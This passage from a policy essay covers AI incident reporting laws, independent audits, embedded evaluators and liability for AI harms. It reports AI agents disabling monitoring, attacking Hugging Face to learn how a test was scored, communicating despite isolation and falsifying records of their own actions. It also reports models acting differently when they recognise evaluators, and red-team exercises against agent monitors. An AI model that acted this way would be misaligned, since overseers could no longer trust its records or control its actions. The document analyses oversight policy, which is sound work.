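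An equivalent for AI would need a place for users, hospitals and victims of attacks to report harms far smaller than a catastrophe. California lets the public report only critical incidents, and officials don't have to review the reports. Developers would have to forward complaints without first deciding whether their model was at fault. They would also have to disclose how many people use each model, because a hundred reports are more worrying if the model has a thousand users than if it has a billion.

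Investigators would need a way to connect an incident to a particular model. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. If developers had been required to log their agents' actions and give investigators access, an investigator could have compared those logs with Hugging Face's evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already has an AI Incidents Monitor and a common format for reports. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the European Commission wants its own monitoring to match that format where possible.

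### Objections to the reporting laws

Opponents of these laws complain that compliance is expensive, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that New York will also make large developers pay a share of the regulator's costs. But the main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, and the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 lets them put the required information in the reports they already publish with new models. A short reporting deadline may still take staff away from an emergency, though California lets a company file a brief report and amend it later.

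Companies also worry about following different rules in each state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls RAISE "another unique state standard". The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to federal funding. For now, California's and New York's rules differ little, and a company that reports every critical incident within 72 hours should usually meet both states' deadlines. Both states can also accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of their own. The objection would be stronger if many more states passed laws with different definitions.

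The third worry is that disclosure will reveal trade secrets or help attackers. SB 53 allows companies to redact published documents for these reasons if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports stay confidential. These rules protect companies well, but they make it harder for one developer to learn from another's near miss, as TWA could not learn from United's.

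Companies may also disclose less if prosecutors use their disclosures against them. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's reports about agents that disabled monitoring and models that are becoming harder to supervise. Lawmakers could offer developers some of the leniency that pilots receive for reporting their own mistakes. The aviation rule does not cover crimes or accidents, and an AI rule would need similar exceptions so that a company could not escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

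## Outside audits and evaluators inside companies

A reporting duty works only once the developer has noticed a problem, so some lawmakers and companies want outsiders to look as well. Anthropic already publishes reports on its models that run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An outsider with enough access could see what the company left out, but would find it harder to spot something the company itself has overlooked.

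### Three tasks for an auditor

An auditor can do three tasks, each requiring different access. The simplest is to check that a developer kept its own rules, for example that it ran every test it promised in its safety framework. An auditor can also repeat the developer's tests to see whether the results hold, or look for faults the developer never thought of.

| Task | Model | Training records | Staff | Internal use |
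|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the developer kept its rules | Not needed | Only those the rules cover | People who approved tests and releases | Records of any use the rules cover |
| Repeating the developer's tests | The exact version tested, with the questions and scoring method | Rarely needed | People who can explain the set-up | Only if the tests cover it |
| Looking for faults nobody thought of | All versions, including unreleased ones | Training data and reward signals | Anyone who has noticed something odd | Full logs |

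Checking whether a company follows its own rules protects the public against broken promises. Repeating its tests exposes invented results and honest mistakes such as a bug in the scoring. But a test that looks for the wrong thing will miss the problem whoever runs it, so only a search for unforeseen faults does much about honest error. An auditor who checked OpenAI's rules or repeated its tests would probably have passed the GPT-4o update that flattered users, while one looking for unforeseen faults might have asked the uneasy testers what was bothering them.

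Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If an auditor uses different enough methods to miss only 20% of the faults the developer missed, the chance that both miss it is 4% (20% × 20%). If the auditor mostly repeats the developer's tests, it might miss 90% of those faults, and the risk falls only to 18%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that an auditor's general skill matters less than its skill at finding faults the developer missed.

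Outsiders can find such faults. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished a three-week attempt to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with Redwood Research. In both, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. But each time they were attacking a single system with a known purpose, which is much easier than searching a general-purpose model for any fault it might have.

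### Illinois's audit duty

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Starting in 2028, each developer above the revenue threshold that California uses must hire an auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.

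The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. To protect secrets, it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials can request the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

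This goes further than California's law, but the audit mostly checks whether the developer followed its own rules. The developer writes the framework and decides which capabilities count as dangerous, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to run the model. A company could therefore pass every audit even if its framework left out the most serious danger.

The Act does leave auditors some room to search more broadly. A framework has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how it manages risks from internal use, so an auditor can check whether the company did that work. An auditor who examines internal controls could also find that warnings from staff don't reach anyone senior.

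Critics asked who would do the audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes one objector who saw nothing in the bill to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Legislators then amended the bill to clarify who could be an auditor, with input from Anthropic among others, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. TechNet, an industry group, still complained that auditors had no national standards or certifications to apply. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, agree that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist".

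### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An annual audit may come long after the decisions it examines. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Amodei promised evaluators the same access as Anthropic's risk teams and the right to publish without the company's editorial control.

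Embedded evaluators are better placed than an annual auditor to find unforeseen faults. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, talk directly to employees and "identify blind spots". An evaluator in the office every day might hear about a vague worry that nobody puts in a report.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early talks with Hugging Face.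 At the end of November, Amodei proposed that legislation on frontier AI include audits and embedded evaluators.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove confidential details. An early example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive for a company that wants to slow the AI race, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead.

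METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation, so readers who can't see it have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. That would make it much harder for Anthropic to mislead anyone, but it would do less about honest mistakes, because an evaluator with the same understanding as the company will be wrong about the same things.

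### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave two METR employees, and a Redwood researcher working with them, access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Their investigation shows what outsiders can learn when a company invites them in and sets the terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in unusual detail.

OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded earlier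 incidents in training and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved, which OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from accessing too. They could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also removed some details of how the main model had been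 trained and used. The investigators had no legal power to overrule any of these restrictions.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another, including hundreds that never joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would be scored. A developer that believed the first explanation might have hidden the answers more carefully without addressing the agents' main motive. The investigators also found that some of the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions had succeeded on a small scale, which matters to anyone who relies on such records to monitor agents.

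These findings were useful to the public and to OpenAI, which drew on them for its own report. But the outsiders could not determine how training had produced agents willing to carry out the attack, which is the most important question for preventing another one. METR thinks finding out could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run all the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changed.

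### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost a major client by auditing strictly. Karpf argues that without government enforcement, industry captures its independent monitors, particularly when a lot of money is involved.

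He also worries about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees around them, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. An evaluator who hopes to join a company has a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody there ever mentions a job.

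SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

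METR bases its claim to independence mainly on its funding and its openness. It doesn't accept payment from companies for its assessments, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free use of companies' models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. It tells readers when a company has redacted something important. Accenture has a weaker claim to independence because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

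But METR still depends on companies for access. In its report on OpenAI, METR admits it knew that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it also shows that a company can influence an evaluator without paying or threatening it.

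Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. Karpf replies that the supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that the threat of heavy fines backs them up. This difference is important because a bank can't send its supervisors home or limit them to seven questions.

Even supervisors with legal powers can miss a danger. The Federal Reserve had supervised Silicon Valley Bank for years when the bank failed in March 2023. The Fed's own review found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. A legal right to be in the building would address Gyges's complaint about authority, but it wouldn't guarantee that evaluators understood what they saw.

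Enron was mainly a case of dishonesty, so it made sense for Congress to make auditors more independent. A 2002 law created a public body to inspect auditors and banned them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also barred a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief had worked for the firm on that company's audit within the past year. Lawmakers could adopt similar rules for AI evaluators, and Illinois's ban on financial interests is a start.

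Independence also helps auditors catch honest mistakes. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, calls putting auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Even evaluators who aren't afraid to speak may come to share their colleagues' assumptions, which makes them more likely to miss whatever their colleagues missed.

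### Whether audit methods keep up

There is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because only someone with the same expertise can properly check each developer's work. By that standard, six METR employees are too few to audit all of Anthropic.

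More access seems to help auditors. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the one that could only talk to the model failed. Four teams are too few to be conclusive, and unlike real auditors, they knew there was something to find.

A model may also behave differently for an auditor. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the models appeared to be working for. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, according to Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, who told Krywko that the field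 doesn't really know how to solve this. Embedded evaluators may look like employees to the model, so they may also get more cautious answers.

Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, since records of ordinary use are more realistic than tests but show only problems that have already occurred.

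Auditors also have far more records than they can read. Many of the records in the OpenAI investigation were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that the agents doing the reading had lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The investigators could not have finished in the time they had without these agents.

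Developers release new models every few months, so an annual audit in Illinois may examine how a company tested models it has already replaced. Embedded evaluators can keep up better, provided they have time to examine a model before the company decides what to do with it.

Outside evaluators can compare companies, which no developer can do. In May 2026 METR published a risk report based on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. One company might dismiss a few such incidents as oddities, but an evaluator who sees similar ones at several companies can warn them all.

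### What an audit would need

An audit doesn't require trusting the developer's motives if the developer can't control it. The law would have to give auditors a right of entry and let them choose their own questions, and someone other than the developer would have to select and pay them. Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, and METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Auditors could therefore leave some evidence out of their published reports, but they would need to be able to show all of it to a public authority.

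To avoid relying on the developer's knowledge as well, auditors would need to search beyond the developer's tests and framework, with their own experts and preferably AI tools from another company. They would also need to know how often they miss faults. Researchers could measure this by planting faults in models, as in Anthropic's experiment, and counting how many the auditors find.

No current arrangement meets all of these conditions. Illinois gives auditors a legal right to see documents but asks them mainly to check compliance, while Anthropic gives METR much closer access, which Anthropic can withdraw. Neither gives the outsider the power to block a release. Tests with planted faults are also limited, because researchers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. An auditor who did well on those tests could still miss a danger that the developer had also missed, and approve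 the model in good faith.

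## Liability and insurance for harm that nobody foresaw

When a developer and its auditors have both missed a danger, a court can still make the developer pay for the harm. The victims notice the problem, so liability doesn't depend on anyone inside the company noticing it first. Once they sue, they can usually demand internal records. But compensation comes after the harm, and a developer can often avoid paying if nobody could have foreseen it.

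### Negligence and Learned Hand's rule

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. A victim must prove that a reasonable developer in the same position would have foreseen harm of that general kind, even if the actual developer did not. A company therefore can't escape liability just because it carelessly failed to consider the danger. If it was careful and the harm still surprised it, it usually isn't liable, and its victims bear the loss.

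The American judge Learned Hand turned reasonable care into a formula in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that a company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss.

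Suppose that $10 million of extra testing would prevent an accident that costs $1 billion. If the true risk of the accident is 5%, the expected loss is $50 million and the testing is well worth the money. A developer who sincerely believes the risk is 0.5% calculates an expected loss of $5 million and skips the testing.

If the accident happens, liability depends on what the court thinks a reasonable developer would have estimated. If 0.5% was a reasonable estimate, the developer wasn't negligent and the victims bear the $1 billion loss. If a reasonable developer would have put the risk above 1%, the developer pays. A developer can be negligent even if it followed common industry practice. In 1932 Hand held a tugboat company liable for not having working radios that could receive storm warnings, although most of its competitors didn't have them either.

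Negligence law can also discourage companies from checking their systems for risks. If an internal study found a 5% risk of an accident, the study would make that accident foreseeable, and the victims' lawyers could show it to a jury. A developer that never did the study could argue that nobody knew about the risk. The lawyers could reply that a reasonable company would have checked, but that is hard to prove for a kind of fault nobody had seen before.

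A developer's claim that a harm was unforeseeable gets weaker each time that kind of harm recurs. Once newspapers had reported that chatbots were encouraging delusions, no developer could plausibly call the next case unforeseeable. Negligence law therefore protects later victims much better than the first ones.

### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives dynamite and a pet tiger as examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He says American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. He thinks frontier AI development is one of them.

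A court might disagree, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, though only a few companies train frontier models. The American Law Institute's influential summary of accident law also requires the danger to be foreseeable. But a developer would only have to foresee that its work was highly dangerous, not how the harm would happen, and leaders who publicly warn of catastrophe would struggle to deny that they foresaw the danger.

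In the example, a strictly liable developer pays the $1 billion even if its estimate was reasonable. The victims get compensation, and a company with better forecasts saves money. But the developer still skips the testing, because it decides before the accident, when it believes the testing would cost $10 million and save $5 million.

Strict liability does give a developer a reason to improve its estimate if it doubts that estimate. Suppose its 0.5% came from a 90% chance that the model was harmless and a 10% chance that the risk was 5%. Without further research, it expects to lose $5 million. If a study could settle the question, the developer would spend $10 million on the precaution only in the 10% of cases where the study found a danger, which averages $1 million. The study is therefore worth up to $4 million. A developer who is certain that the risk is 0.5% would pay nothing for it.

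In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that only strict liability encourages companies to look for new ways to make AI safer, since reasonable care requires only well-established practices. The tugboat case suggests that this is slightly too strong, but the radios Hand pointed to already existed, and no judge can call a company careless for failing to use a safety method that nobody has invented.

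Product liability mixes strict liability with negligence. The victim must show that the product was defective but need not show that its maker was careless. However, American courts often judge a design by whether a better one would have avoided foreseeable risks, and makers usually have to warn only of dangers they knew about or could have discovered. Foresight therefore matters in many claims that lawyers call strict liability.

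### Europe's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software, including AI systems, as a product under product liability law. The 1985 rules it replaces left this unclear. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), which moved the date by one day.

Under the directive, victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they don't have to prove fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. Medically recognised psychological harm counts, so a user whose chatbot worsened a psychosis might have a claim. Only people can claim, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used these rules to recover the cost of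 the attack on its servers.

The most important provision for honest error is a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. A company escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not what the company itself knew. OpenAI probably couldn't have used this defence for the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, because a simple test would have revealed the flattery.

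A company could more easily defend a model that misbehaved only in rare situations no test had covered. The company could argue that nobody yet knows how to read a model's intentions from its parameters, and many independent scientists would agree. Developers could therefore avoid paying for the damage because of the same ignorance that makes frontier AI dangerous.

This defence has two limits. A company that runs its model on its own servers keeps control of it, so the defence should end once somebody finds a way to discover the defect. Member states can also remove the defence for some types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg dropped it entirely under the old rules.

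The EU also considered an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims sue under national laws that require fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume in some circumstances that the AI had caused the harm. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally withdrew it that October. The directive would have made carelessness easier to prove, but it would have done little for people harmed by the AI of a developer that had taken reasonable care.

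### What the suits against OpenAI must prove

American courts are now considering some of these questions. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, particularly for children. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants industry-wide policies (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

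Most of the states rely on consumer protection law, which can cover honest mistakes. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a Florida ruling that a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A chief executive's sincere but wrong claim that a product is safe could be deceptive under that test. Foresight matters more for the penalty, which can reach $10,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Other states' laws differ in how much knowledge they require.

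A developer could avoid some of these claims by promising less, without making its model safer. The states have therefore added claims that don't depend on promises. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that Arizona accuses OpenAI of unfairly offering a dangerous product without adequate testing, and that Arkansas adds claims of negligence and defective design.

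Florida's complaint shows how much foresight matters to each type of claim.

| Claim | What Florida alleges | Whether real surprise would help OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | OpenAI's safety claims were likely to mislead consumers | Mainly by reducing penalties |
| Negligence | The harms were foreseeable, and OpenAI tested and warned too little | Yes, if a reasonable company would also have been surprised |
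| Gross negligence | OpenAI consciously disregarded a danger it knew or should have known about | Yes, strongly |
| Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary users expect, and a better design could have reduced foreseeable risks | Less, because users' expectations don't depend on what OpenAI knew |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew or should have known of the dangers | Yes, if nobody could have known |
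| Fraud | OpenAI told families that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers when it knew or should have known otherwise | Yes, because honest belief is normally a defence to fraud |

Florida also cites warnings by OpenAI's leaders to argue that they knew ChatGPT could cause harm, up to human extinction, and released it anyway. But a general warning about extinction is poor evidence that anyone foresaw a chatbot encouraging a particular user's suicide. Florida also alleges that OpenAI ignored safety warnings from its own scientists, which would be much better evidence if the state can prove it.

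Individuals and families have sued too. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, and its partners filed four more suits on the day the eight states sued. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, makes both strict liability and negligence claims over ChatGPT's design. If the court decides that OpenAI couldn't reasonably have foreseen the harm, the negligence claim would fail but the strict liability claim might survive.

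A woman sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to throw out the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned. That argument is strong if the question is whether OpenAI could have predicted this attack, but much weaker if the question is whether it could have predicted that some users would discuss violent plans with ChatGPT.

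So far the rulings have been preliminary. In May 2025 another federal judge in Florida ruled that a mother could pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions. In April 2026 a judge in California refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a dispute over whether related state cases should come first. Neither judge decided that a company was at fault. Such suits can be expensive even without a verdict. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety on its social networks.

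### Insurance as a second estimate

A developer that underestimates a risk may do too little to prevent the harm, even if it knows it would have to pay damages. Compulsory insurance might correct this, because the insurer makes its own estimate of the risk. Suppose an insurer puts the risk in the earlier example at 3%. It would charge about $30 million, plus its costs and profit, to cover the $1 billion loss, but almost nothing if the developer did the extra testing. The developer would then spend $10 million on testing to save about $30 million on insurance, even if it still believed the risk was only 0.5%.

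| Rule | Who bears the $1 billion loss | Whether the developer does the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if 0.5% was a reasonable estimate | Victims | No |
| Negligence, if a reasonable developer would have estimated 5% | Developer | No |
| Strict liability | Developer | No |
| Strict liability with an insurer that estimates 3% | Insurer | Yes |

Insurers have improved safety in this way before. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company, was founded in 1866, when boilers often exploded. It sent its own inspectors to check the boilers it insured. Unlike most auditors, an insurer loses its own money when it misses a fault.

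Weil wants lawmakers to require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to convince an insurer that it was safe enough to cover, or convince investors to set aside enough money to pay for the harm. The requirement would also have to apply before release, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

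But insurers have very little data about AI catastrophes. Under the 3/n rule, an insurer with 60 company-years of records and no disaster could exclude only yearly risks above 5%. It couldn't tell the developer's 0.5% estimate from the true figure in the example. It would have to rely on technical evidence, much of it from the developer, and might repeat the developer's mistake.

AI failures can also affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies worth $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the chance of six or more in one year is about 1 in 2,000, so $50 million will almost always be enough to pay them. If all the customers use the same model and any failure affects all of them, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion that year.

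Partly for this reason, some insurers would rather not cover AI. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude it from ordinary business policies. Since January 2026 insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would leave most of a $1 billion loss uninsured. A legal requirement to carry insurance would create demand for larger policies, but it can't force insurers to sell them at a price developers can afford.

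The worst harms may exceed what any developer or insurer can pay. Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, but most of that depends on future profits, which would probably disappear after a catastrophe. Insurers worldwide pay somewhat more than $100 billion for natural disasters in a typical recent year. A company can't lose more than it has, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than to prevent a smaller one that would still bankrupt it.

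### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. When an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, he wants courts to make its developer pay punitive damages for the larger risk.

In his example, an AI system recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from the people in charge. The drug injures 100 patients, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

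0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each patient would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer who made an honest mistake usually does not have to pay them. Weil would drop that requirement, which makes his plan one of the few aimed directly at honest error. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 200 times as large. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement, but they would have to deal with that constitutional limit.

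It is also unclear how a jury could arrive at 0.2%. An estimate of 0.02% would reduce the damages to $200 million, and one of 2% would raise them to $20 billion. Weil replies that a regulator has to guess at the same risk earlier, before a failure has revealed something about the system's faults. This is a fair point, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate reliable.

The calculation also assumes that a dangerous system will cause a smaller accident first. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems led to a lawsuit over such an accident, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The jury could multiply the damages by ten to correct this, but the company might not be able to pay. Weil admits that his plan works badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come first. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts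 that companies might learn to eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic ones. He would base the damages partly on how closely the risk of the small accident is linked to the risk of catastrophe, so that a company would save more by preventing an accident when doing so also made a catastrophe less likely.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article in Lawfare prompted Weil's reply, see lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. They worry that strict liability will hinder innovation, that courts move too slowly, and that irrational developers will press ahead regardless of the cost. Weil answers that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that legislation could settle the rules in advance. The third worry is the most serious when developers make honest mistakes,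 because a developer who sincerely thinks a catastrophe is impossible won't expect to pay damages for one. Weil relies on compulsory insurance to bring in "a more cautious decision-maker", so his plan needs insurers who can accurately judge risks that developers have misjudged.

### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the full cost of a possible reactor accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy private insurance but capped their total liability. The government promised to cover part of the remaining loss.

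Since 1975 reactor operators have gradually taken over the government's share. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to a cap of roughly $16 billion. For the most serious accidents, operators also give up the defense that they weren't negligent, so victims can recover money after an honest error, but only up to the cap. Insurers paid about $70 million over Three Mile Island, well within today's limits, but the Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion.

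Weil thinks this would be a bad model for AI. A cap makes sense if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but he wants developers to worry about the worst outcomes, which a cap would let them ignore. He adds that regulators know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

The shared pool may be more useful than the cap. Because every operator pays for a serious accident at any reactor, each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. A similar pool would give frontier developers a financial reason to report a rival's dangerous practices, even if the rival believed those practices were safe. But there are more than 90 American reactors and only a handful of frontier developers. Five companies contributing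 $166 million each would raise $830 million, so each would have to promise far more.

The United States has never relied on liability alone to keep nuclear reactors safe. An operator needs a federal licence before it can start a reactor, however much insurance it has bought.

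## Permission to train or release, and checks on compliance

A nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts a reactor, but no American law requires an AI developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. China comes closer to such a requirement. Since 2023, companies there have had to register public chatbots and put them through a security assessment, though the assessment deals largely with politically sensitive content. Several people now want American law to apply before an AI system causes harm, and their proposals range from official testing to a worldwide ban.

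The plans differ in how much they require someone to predict. An official who must decide whether a model is safe knows as little as its developer does about what it will do, but an official can check whether 60 days have passed, or how many chips a company has used, without that knowledge.

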